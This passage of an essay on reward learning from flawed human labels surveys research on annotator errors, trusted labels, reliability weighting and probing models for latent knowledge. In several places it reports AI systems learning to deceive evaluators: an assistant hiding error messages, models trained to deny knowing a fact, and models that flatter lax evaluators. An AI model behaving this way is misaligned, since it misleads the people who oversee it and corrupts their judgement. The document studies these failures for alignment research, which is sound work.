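With s averaging about 50, the average offer is $31.25. An observer who assumes a constant value of $25 and random noise will notice after enough offers that the noise doesn't average out. Then either the buyer values the keyboard at $25 and is biased towards the number, or the buyer is unbiased and really does value keyboards more after mentioning a high number. Both explanations use the same formula and are about equally simple. More offers would help the observer estimate the formula more precisely,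 but wouldn't show which part of it, if any, is a mistake.

The labels in the honesty example are ambiguous in the same way. They can show how much hedging lowers a reply's chance of being chosen, but not whether annotators value honesty and misjudge it or value a confident answer for its own sake.

### Assumptions that could settle the question

One critic of the theorem replied that it proves too much. The same tricks would produce absurd alternatives in physics, such as laws that list everything that ever happens, yet physicists still explain the universe by simple laws and initial conditions. The reply is strongest against the conjecture that the intended explanation is longer than its rivals. If the shortest way to predict people uses their values, the intended explanation might be as short as any. But the sign-flipped version would still be almost as short.

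Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which it can't derive from behaviour. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong defines these as anything that distinguishes between pairs of planner and reward function that are compatible with the same behaviour. One such assumption is that people are fully rational, but it is a bad one here because it makes the learner treat every bias as a value. People must share better assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

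A developer can also assume that annotators make only certain kinds of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how researchers have made models of human behaviour more accurate by building in findings from psychology, such as how people discount future rewards. In the honesty example, a developer could assume that hedging never matters in itself, so any effect it has on annotators is a mistake. The labels would then be enough to estimate the size of the mistake. But if some hedging is evasive, the developer would be correcting a sound judgement.

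Pretraining may supply many of these assumptions. Language models learn from a vast amount of text in which people describe each other as gullible, overconfident or short-sighted, and from hardly any in which people want the opposite of everything they seem to want and are bad at getting it. A pretrained model is therefore unlikely to settle on the sign-flipped explanation. Pretraining helps less in choosing between "people value honesty but trust confident answers too much" and "people like confident answers", because the text contains plenty of support for both.

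### The same scores, opposite decisions

Li and Cai show that this ambiguity can affect practical decisions, even in a very small example. Items have three independent properties, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 equally often. Two supervisors give every item a score:

g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The student is a linear model that can detect u and z but not v. The right score is either ½u + v or its opposite, −½u − v. The items, the supervisors' scores and any students trained on them look the same to a developer in both cases. The table gives average squared errors.

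| | Right score is ½u + v | Right score is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student trained with the best weights | 2 | 2 |
| Student trained with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

In the first case, the developer would do better to use supervisor 1 directly than to train a student on its scores, but in the second, the student is better. The best weights are also reversed, and using one case's weights in the other raises the student's error from 2 to 3. Without further information, equal weights are the safest choice.

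One exact trusted label would settle the matter, because the two possible right scores have opposite signs on every item. Real cases need more labels, but the number can still be modest. For m supervisors, Li and Cai prove that n trusted labels are enough to choose weights with an expected excess error of at most

B(m − 1)/n

where B is an upper limit on the average squared trusted score for any item. With five supervisors and B = 1, 400 trusted labels keep the excess below 0.01. The cost doesn't depend on how complicated the student is, because the labels only have to choose between combinations of students that the developer can already train.

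### What trusted labels can miss

Weighting annotators differently can't remove an error that they all make to the same degree. If they all give unhedged replies an extra half point, any weighted average of their scores will too. The developer has to measure the error against trusted labels and subtract it, or train on the trusted labels instead.

*Wrong Together* (2026) tests such a correction on language models that simulate people's answers to questions in different countries. The simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Measuring their common error on some countries and subtracting it on others reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. The correction did not change how much the simulators disagreed with each other, so the improvement could not have been detected from their disagreement.

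Randomly chosen trusted labels may also miss the items that matter. If a shared error affects 4% of pairs, as in the honesty example, 50 trusted labels have a 13% chance of including none of them, and 100 labels have a 1.7% chance. If an error affects one pair in 1,000, even 1,000 trusted labels have a 37% chance of missing it. Li and Cai prove that such gaps can dominate the remaining error when rare items matter a lot.

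Trusted labels can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab point out that when researchers measure several judges against one imperfect source, each mistake in that source looks like an error the judges share. They recommend adding a second source whose mistakes are independent of the first's. Researchers can then multiply each judge's apparent error according to one source by its apparent error according to the other. On average, the sources' mistakes cancel out, and only the judges' errors remain. An exact check and a separate judge would work better for this than two similar language models, which probably make some of the same mistakes.

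### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Annotators may share an error because none of them can see what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only a partial record, forms a belief about what really happened, and rates the record by how good the outcome would be on average under that belief. The evaluator otherwise follows the standard model of RLHF, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. Under these assumptions, ordinary RLHF trains the system to do what looks best to the evaluator.

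Let J be the average value of the system's behaviour and J_obs its average value as it appears to the evaluator. J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If training replaces the best behaviour with behaviour that only looks best, J_obs rises and J falls, so the evaluator must overestimate the system more, underestimate it less, or both. This argument is the core of the paper's main theorem, which covers cases where the same events always produce the same record.

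The researchers call the first result *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Neither requires the system to intend anything. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. If evaluators are too trusting of a log without errors, the assistant learns to hide the messages. In overjustification, the system gives up real value to make its good work visible. If evaluators are too suspicious of a short log, the assistant learns to fill it with details they would rather not read.

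Even if the developer knows exactly what evaluators believe when they see each record, the ratings may not be enough to determine the values. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, the ratings reveal only the average value of these two outcomes. If evaluators think both are equally likely and the average is 5, both outcomes could have a value of 5, or the value could be 1 without suppression and 9 with it. A system that learned the second pair of values would prefer to suppress the messages. In general, the ratings cannot rule out any change in the values that, for every record, averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs.

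In other cases, knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough to separate values from errors. Lang, Foote and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for those beliefs, in four small simulations with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while the version that accounts for beliefs learned it in three of the four. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings had left the values ambiguous. They also prove that when the ratings leave no ambiguity about the values, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values.

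*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of a few features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, because real evaluators don't form a probability for every possible sequence of events. A rating is the sum of the features the evaluator believes are present, each weighted by how much the evaluator values it. The values are fully determined if the evaluator's beliefs vary in enough different ways.

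In the honesty example, suppose annotators believe that every unhedged reply is accurate and every hedged one is inaccurate. Their ratings then show only how much they value accuracy and confidence combined. Their rating of an unhedged reply they know to be false, such as a wrong answer to a simple sum, would show how much they value confidence alone. Labels on easy questions could therefore help a developer interpret labels on hard ones, but only if the developer knows what annotators believe in both cases.

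Errors can also enter earlier, through the learner's model of its environment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how errors in this model distort the beliefs the learner derives from it, and then its estimate of the reward.

### Many weak labels or a few trusted ones?

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many trusted labels to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using language tasks with known correct answers. They set hypothetical prices of $0.10 for a weak label from a small model and $1 for a correct label. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

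On average over five tasks, the best choice of labels depended on the budget. With budgets up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the developer couldn't afford enough of either kind for training to level off. At $256 and $512, a mixture worked best, because the model had learned most of what it could from weak labels and the remaining money was better spent on correct ones. At $1,024 and above, it was best to buy only correct labels. The next table gives the best results on three of the tasks.

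| Budget | Share of labels that were weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On these three tasks, some weak labels were still useful at $1,025, so the boundary between the regimes isn't sharp. The shares are percentages of the number of labels, not of spending. At $257, a 90% share means roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, and the two groups cost about the same.

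Larger models may need fewer trusted labels. On a test of general knowledge, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, though OpenAI's additional training may have made this test unusually easy for it. If the trend continues, today's much larger models would benefit from trusted labels even on small budgets.

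For a shared error, however, it matters which items get the trusted labels. Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the items the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. At $257, this gave 79% accuracy instead of 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. This method would probably be poor at finding shared errors, because a model that has learned such an error is as confident on the pairs the annotators get wrong as on the others.

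### What would make a label about values trustworthy?

Mallen and Belrose could get correct labels because their tasks came with an answer key. Honesty has a partial answer key, since someone with enough time can check whether trials of a supplement disagree or whether a poet wrote a certain line. By checking more carefully, Hosking and colleagues found many factual errors that crowdworkers had missed. When annotators share a factual mistake, slower and better-informed checking can supply trusted labels.

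This is harder for questions such as whether it is dishonest to leave out an upsetting detail. In *Learning known information when the information is not*, Armstrong rejects the common assumption that people already know their true reward function. He thinks they have clear preferences only within partial, simplified pictures of the world, and that some process must combine these preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also treats people's preferences as partly constructed. If so, careful reflection helps create the answer, and reflecting in another way might create a different one.

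Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that this happens. In one study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after researchers argued for one of the answers. In another, people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Philosophers have proposed *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two fit together. Mindermann and Armstrong call such proposals "underdefined and disputed".

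Deliberation can still remove some errors. In one proposal, trained people from different backgrounds discuss a series of questions. An AI system then drafts principles from their answers and works out what the principles would mean in practice, and the participants criticise and revise the draft. This should correct mistakes made by rushing or overlooking a consequence. But a persuasive argument or a biased AI system could lead everyone to the same new mistake, and their agreement would hide it.

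A developer could ask separate panels the same questions, varying the order and who presents the arguments. If the panels reach different verdicts, the result depends on the procedure, so neither verdict should serve as an answer key yet. If the panels agree, they may still share an error. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that every test that uses human annotations as its reference has this limit, because a model that repeats the annotators' errors will match their annotations.

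Treating the panels' verdicts as correct is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. It assumes that people judge honesty better after checking the facts and hearing objections, which is fairly modest. This would be enough to reject the sign-flipped explanation, and probably to correct the labels on the supplement and the line of verse. But more verdicts from the same panels couldn't confirm the assumption.

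## Is it better to model the annotators openly?

Adding noise and stopping training early are both meant to keep a model from learning how annotators behave. A developer can instead tell the model who gave each label, or under what conditions, so that it can learn the annotators' errors as facts about the annotators. When the model is in use, the developer changes that information to describe a better annotator.

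Suppose annotators with one minute per pair choose the false reply "Yes, it prevents colds" 90% of the time, and annotators with ten minutes choose it 50% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, a reward model trained only on the replies and labels learns that annotators choose the false reply 70% of the time. If the model is also given the time limit, it can learn both rates, and the developer can have it predict how an annotator with a whole day would choose.

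Modeling the annotators openly calls for the opposite kind of data from what Wentworth proposes. The model has to learn how the groups differ, and random flips shrink that difference along with every other pattern in the labels. At a noise rate of 0.3, they reduce the 40-point gap between the groups to 16 points. Extra labels do no harm, because learning the annotators is part of the aim.

### Do models pick up who labelled an item?

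Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three datasets written by crowdworkers. They trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, with and without an ID for the annotator who wrote each example.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | science questions | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | common-sense questions | 53.6% | 55.3% |
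| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two gains are statistically significant. BERT could also recognise some annotators from the text alone. On a scale where 1 means finding all of an annotator's examples and no others, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive annotators in CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for the most productive ones in MNLI.

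Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 12 to 23 points when Geva and colleagues tested the model on small groups of annotators whose work it hadn't seen. To check whether new annotators' examples were simply harder, they held out each of the most productive annotators in turn, then moved 10–30% of that person's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model's unfamiliarity with the annotator explained much of the difficulty.

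However, these annotators wrote the examples. Someone who only chooses between two replies adds nothing to the text, so a reward model can't identify who supplied a label unless the developer provides that information.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied people who only rated texts. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a new text, using about 147,000 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness from five datasets. Giving the model the rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, and giving it the rater's ID improved them much more. Neither made a noticeable difference for raters who weren't in the training data. The model had mostly used the demographic details to identify individual raters, since the details helped with raters whose combination was unique but not consistently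 with raters who shared theirs with many others.

Annotator IDs can therefore help a model separate one annotator's habits from another's, but they can't represent someone whose labels aren't in the training data. The careful, well-informed annotator a developer wants is usually missing from that data.

### Describing raters in words

A written description might carry over to new people. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, produce one in two steps:

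1. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and lists values or beliefs that might explain them. This list is the person's *value profile*.
2. A second model, trained on other people's profiles and ratings, reads the profile and predicts the person's remaining ratings.

The second model gave "moral" a probability of 92% for the item "Choosing not to get a vaccine" under a profile that stressed individual liberty, and gave "immoral" 94% under one that put the collective good first.

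On the four large datasets, the best profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings they came from. This percentage is a share of what a few example ratings reveal about a person, not of all the variation between people. The last column of the table gives the reduction in the model's average prediction penalty, compared with using no information about the rater.

| What people judged | Accuracy with no rater information | With a profile | With up to 32 of the rater's own ratings | Penalty removed by the profile |
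|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey questions | 52.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 12% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 11% |
| Toxic chatbot conversations | 71.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 11% |
| Moral questions | 59.2% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 34% |

The moral questions make the method look better than it is, because each "rater" in that dataset is a single value, right or duty. When the raters were real people, nearly nine-tenths of the penalty remained. Part of that must come from people contradicting themselves, which no description of them could predict.

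Profiles also mix values with mistakes. In the chatbot data, sorting everyone into just two profiles preserved 60% of the useful information. One of these profiles includes both a "narrow definition of toxicity", which could be a considered view, and a "lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", which sounds like an error. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that the first model may pick one arbitrarily.

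Shared errors are a worse problem because a profile improves predictions only where annotators differ. If all annotators trust unhedged replies to the same degree, recording this in their profiles doesn't improve predictions. The second model learns that trust as part of how everyone rates.

### Weighting each comparison by its reliability

It may be enough to know when an annotator deserves trust. The Bradley–Terry model can include a reliability parameter, β:

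P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(r_a − r_b))

At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at higher β the annotator chooses the higher-scoring reply more consistently. Researchers usually set one β for all labels. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates each worker's reliability together with the scores, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for error rates.

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed a finer adjustment in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), a workshop paper. They adjust the model for how well an annotator's feedback should match that person's true preferences, which in effect gives each comparison i its own β:

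P(a preferred to b) = σ(β_i(r_a − r_b))

β_i is high for comparisons the annotator could easily judge and low for those that needed knowledge the annotator lacked. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, this approach produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

β_i can be estimated from a model's prediction of how hard the comparison is, or from signals such as the time an annotator spent. Time may be a poor guide. *ResponseRank* (2025) used response times to estimate how strongly annotators preferred a reply, and found only a weak signal, even when it compared times only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length.

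A β_i that depends only on the pair also can't reverse a mistake that most annotators make. When nine in ten choose the false reply about the supplement, the best-fitting difference in scores is 2.2/β_i. This favours the false reply at any positive β_i, and a lower β_i makes the difference larger. Lowering β_i helps only indirectly, by reducing the pair's influence on the model during training. A model that treats similar pairs alike may then follow the more reliable ones instead.

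Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get around this by letting β depend on which reply the annotator chose. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ sets how suspicious a choice must look before it loses much weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

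A minority of annotators can now outvote the majority. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the unbiased answer higher if that answer's share of the labels times its β is larger than the biased answer's share times its β. If one annotator in four chooses the unbiased answer, the product is 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24 for the unbiased answer and 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 for the biased one, so the unbiased answer gets the higher score.

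The researchers tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, including anchoring, the bias in Armstrong's keyboard example. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times in four. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. Models trained with the same β for every label, or with a random one, gave it about 1.7% of the time. When five labels in six were biased, the model trained with the adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time.

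These gains depend on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases where it picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, the method beat a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used a small set of trusted labels, 20 checked examples of each bias, to find where the judge was systematically backwards, and reversed its scores there. Without this check, a judge with the annotators' bias toward unhedged replies would discount the few correct labels, as reliability weighting can.

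The researchers worry about paternalism, since a language model overrules what people said they preferred. They defend the practice by saying they use it only for errors that psychologists have long studied.

### Training under a described evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) put a description of the evaluator in the prompt. During training, the description matches the flawed evaluator who judged each example. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a stricter evaluator who never appeared in training.

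In the guarded diamond example, this idea would let a developer train the reporter on prompts that describe a person watching the camera, then use it with a prompt that describes a person who sees everything in the vault. Even a human simulator would then report that the diamond is gone, because such a person would say so.

The first of two small experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B on political texts written from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the perspective. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who favoured neither side, and another language model graded whether the replies treated opposing requests on the same topic equally well.

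In the second experiment, Qwen2.5 7B checked users' answers to one-digit sums. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for approving one, depending on how "suggestible" the evaluator was. The prompts stated suggestibility levels from 33% to 100% in training and 0% in the test. As a control, the researchers trained models on randomly shuffled descriptions.

| | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions | Before this training |
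|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness (higher is better) | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Wrong answers approved (lower is better) | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |

The shuffled descriptions had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the content of the descriptions. But the original Llama model, given the same description of an unbiased evaluator, was more even-handed than any trained version. The method undid a little less than half of the damage caused by the biased texts. A developer who could leave those texts out would do better, except that the original model refused more often (8.7% against 0.5%). The grader also came from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, and Harris and colleagues treat the result only as an indication of the effect's direction.

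The average for the sums covers nine training runs, of which six learned to follow the description and three remained as sycophantic as the original model. If those three stayed at about 47%, the other six averaged about 9%. The percentages seem to be shares of all the sums, about half of which came with a wrong answer. If so, the original model and the three failed runs approved nearly every wrong answer.

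The unseen evaluators were also closer to those in training than they seem. For evaluators with a suggestibility below 67%, which was half the training range, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than approving it. At 0%, the model only had to keep doing what had earned more with the least suggestible evaluators. In the political experiment, an evaluator who favours neither side lies between the progressive and conservative ones. Neither experiment included a mistake that every evaluator in training made, which is the case that matters when all annotators trust unhedged replies.

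### Which annotator should the model imitate?

To handle an error that annotators share, a developer first has to make them vary in how often they make it. Giving them different time limits, giving them different access to sources, or recruiting people with different levels of expertise could plausibly do this. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed many factual errors that the researchers caught, so a model trained on labels from both groups could learn how careful checking changes the labels. But developers won't know which differences to create or record if nobody has noticed the error.

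The developer then has to extrapolate. In the example with time limits, the share of annotators who choose the false reply falls from 90% at one minute to 50% at ten. If the log-odds keep falling at that rate, the share reaches 10% at 19 minutes. If extra time helps only annotators who know where to look up trials, the share may never drop much below 50%. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, and the model's prediction for "a whole day" depends on which one it learned. Labels from annotators who actually had a day would show which is right, but a developer who can get those already has trusted labels.

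Harris and colleagues discuss two further objections. The first is that descriptions of evaluators will contain mistakes, which the model will learn. They reply that it's easier to describe how feedback came about than to give perfect feedback. This is convincing for time limits but much less so for unnoticed biases. Lang and Forré have also tried to relax the need for an exact model of what evaluators believe. The second objection is that a model may treat the description as a clue about which real evaluators it faces, and discount it if the evaluator described never existed. Harris and colleagues expect the model to take the description at face value at least to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

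Training can also weaken a model's ability to follow such descriptions. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current methods of teaching models to follow instructions make them worse at adapting to particular people's judgements. Both models that Harris and colleagues used had been trained to follow instructions.

The method is risky even when it works, because the model learns to be honest with strict evaluators and to flatter lax ones. In the experiment with sums, the model approved more wrong answers as the evaluator's stated suggestibility rose. Anyone who can edit the prompt could bring the flattery back, and the model might flatter on its own if it found other evidence that the evaluator was lax.

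Finally, someone has to write the description of the ideal evaluator, and that description is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. The ideal evaluator in the political experiment gives all perspectives "equal intellectual rigor", but someone who thinks the evidence on a question favours one side might want a different evaluator. For honesty, "someone whom confidence never sways" would be a poor choice, because an expert's confidence is sometimes good evidence.

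Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their own value profiles, so that they decide which values a system attributes to them. This works well for taste and personal conviction but less well for errors, since people who don't know that a confident tone misleads them have no reason to remove a preference for it from their profiles.

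## How can one test whether a model has learned the values or the annotators?

Developers usually test a trained model on labels they kept out of its training. If those labels come from the same annotators, the test favours a model that has learned the annotators over one that has learned the values, and no model can score higher than a perfect human simulator. In the honesty example, the annotator model matches 90% of fresh labels and the honesty model only 86.8%.

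Chong and colleagues measured how misleading it can be to test a model on noisy labels. They trained a language model to tag parts of speech in tweets, with eight levels of label noise from 0 to 20%, and scored it against both noisy labels and experts' labels. When the errors were random or confused certain categories, accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high. With the more challenging kinds of human error, accuracy on the experts' labels fell steadily as noise increased, but accuracy on the noisy labels appeared to rise, so a developer without the experts' labels would have seen only an improvement.

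### Trusted labels where annotators go wrong

The most direct test uses pairs of replies on which most annotators choose the wrong one, with a trusted label for each pair. The developer counts how often the model agrees with the trusted label, which would be always if it had learned honesty and never if it had learned the annotators' choices.

Suppose a team has 200 such pairs and its model's choice matches the trusted label on 130 of them, or 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), about 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 72%. The model repeats the annotators' mistake on roughly a third of the pairs, so it only partly copies them.

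Randomly chosen pairs would waste most of the trusted labels. If annotators and the intended values differ on 5% of pairs, only about 25 of 500 random trusted labels can distinguish the honesty model from the annotator model, because the two give the same answer on the rest. A result of 65% on 25 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 84%, and finding 200 pairs where the models differ would take about 4,000 random trusted labels.

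Testing only where two models disagree takes fewer human labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, compared image classifiers by asking people only about the photographs on which two classifiers differed most. Starting from 168,000 unlabelled photographs, they could distinguish two networks with almost identical accuracy on the standard test. They could have started with more photographs without needing more human labels. A team could do the same with its reward model and a language model that was never trained on the crowd's labels. The method can't find mistakes that both models make, though, and these may be common. On a separate collection of 7,500 difficult photographs, the same two networks gave the same wrong answer 3,149 times.

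*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared models on mislabelled items alone. It used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets, and five crowdworkers checked each flagged label (or a sample, for the two largest sets). In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, most workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 images. On such images, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had apparently learned more of the labelling process's systematic errors, which ordinary test accuracy counted as correct answers.

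Burns and colleagues found the opposite with language models, but their students were copying a smaller model rather than people.

The corrected labels also came from a crowd, so they can't reveal mistakes that nearly all crowdworkers make. Northcutt and colleagues also used one network's predictions to flag the ImageNet labels, which may have biased the comparison against similar networks.

### Two ways to misread the result

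Some wrong labels are only slips, which are not useful for this test. In the honesty example, 132 of the 1,000 recorded labels are wrong, and 96 of those are slips on ordinary pairs, where the annotator model gives the right answer. If a team tested on all 132, the annotator model would match the trusted label 73% of the time and look fairly honest. The team can avoid this by collecting several more crowd labels for each pair and keeping only the pairs that most annotators get wrong.

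The trusted labels may be wrong too. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. One person listened to 197 clips to check the labels. All seven of the project's labellers contradicted that person on three clips, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

An error rate like this matters a great deal if the team finds its test pairs by checking random ones. Suppose the annotators' majority label is wrong on 5% of pairs and the trusted label is wrong on 2%, independently. The two then conflict on 6.8% of pairs, and the trusted label is wrong in 28% of those conflicts. A model that always gave the correct label would therefore agree with the trusted label on only 72% of the conflicts. If the team instead starts with pairs where the majority label is wrong about half the time, only about 2% of the conflicts come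 from mistaken trusted labels.

### Planting a known error

A team can also add an error of its own to the training labels and see whether the model reproduces it. For instance, it could relabel some pairs so that the reply ending in a question always wins, train a model on them, and test it on new pairs where annotators preferred the other reply. A second model, trained with the same number of random flips, shows how much of the damage comes from the pattern. Cho and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they flipped labels based on reply length. The method needs no trusted labels, because the team knows which labels it changed.

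A team can also vary the size of the planted error. In a simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026), an item's true score is a weighted sum of 20 random features, with weights w. A biased teacher uses the weights w + μv instead, where v is a random direction of length 1 and μ sets the strength of the bias. With typical values of w and v, the teacher is wrong on about 7% of pairs at μ = 1 and 25% at μ = 4.5. By training at several strengths, the team can find how large the bias must be before its model learns it.

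A model that reproduces a rare planted error will probably also reproduce the annotators' simple, common habits. But a model that ignores the planted error may still learn the annotators' real errors. For example, it could miss a planted preference for answers that end with a question and still learn the annotators' trust in confident answers, if pretraining taught it a lot about that trust and nothing about the planted preference.

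A team that suspects its annotators of a particular habit can look for it in a reward model simple enough to read. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits reward models that score a text on a list of named behaviours and add up the weighted scores. In one case, the language model Gemma labelled texts according to Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. This check only covers behaviours on the list.

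### Quirky models and what probes recover

A model that repeats an annotator's error may not represent the right answer at all, or it may represent the right answer internally and still give the annotator's. Only the second kind of model is a human simulator. To study the difference, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice".

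They built 12 datasets, each with its own kind of error. In one, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would agree that 12 + 5 = 27. In another, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and Bob says it does whenever the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". That rule comes from a pattern earlier researchers found in crowdworkers' data.

The researchers then trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The most demanding test had three steps:

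1. Train a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice's name and the correct labels.
2. Apply it to the hardest quarter of the questions, in prompts with Bob's name.
3. Check whether its verdicts follow the correct answers or Bob's.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to follow Bob scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in its training. The model's activations usually still contained the right answers even when it gave Bob's wrong ones.

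Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to flag unusual patterns in the activations, using only Alice's easy questions. It could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95.

Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those on later layers sometimes predicted the answer the model was about to give. Two kinds of probe that need no labels each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, which is how people would want to use them, they recovered only 15% and 36%.

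These models learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts, and a name in the prompt indicated when to give wrong ones. Crowd labels contain no such signal, so training on them does less to make a reward model keep the truth separate from what annotators say.

A result from Burns and colleagues is more encouraging, because their student models never saw correct labels during training. A probe trained with correct labels on a large pretrained model's activations was right 72% of the time on average. After the model had trained on a weak supervisor's flawed labels, the same kind of probe was right 78% of the time, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. A model trained fully on correct labels was right 82% of the time.

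Researchers without access to the activations can try questioning the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In the most effective techniques, the auditor wrote the first words of a reply and let the model continue. But the auditor was looking for one specific secret, and an unsuspected habit spread over thousands of labels would be harder to ask about.

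### Varying the labels and the noise

All the tests so far examine a model at one point in its training. A team can learn more by training several copies, some on smaller samples of the crowd labels and some on the full set with some labels flipped at random. It then measures how often each copy agrees with the annotators, separately for the pairs they mislabeled and the pairs they labeled correctly.

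If adding more labels makes the model agree with the annotators more often on pairs they get right and less often on pairs they get wrong, the model is getting closer to the values. If agreement rises on both, it is learning the annotators. Extra noise that only slows learning moves both agreement rates towards 50%.

This gives a fairly direct test of Wentworth's proposal. A team could train one model on 50,000 labels, with enough flipped at random to raise the noise rate from 0.1 to 0.3, and another on 9,600 of the original labels, which would be worth about as much to an ideal learner. If both models do equally well on the pairs annotators get right, but the one trained on noisier labels copies clearly fewer of the annotators' mistakes, then adding noise has a benefit that shrinking the dataset doesn't. If both copy the mistakes equally, adding noise is no better than deleting labels.

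If the model learns the annotators' habits as early as it learns the values, even the copy trained on the fewest labels will repeat the annotators' mistakes. Results also vary between training runs, so the team should train each version more than once before drawing strong conclusions from a small difference.

### Does the model predict annotators too well?

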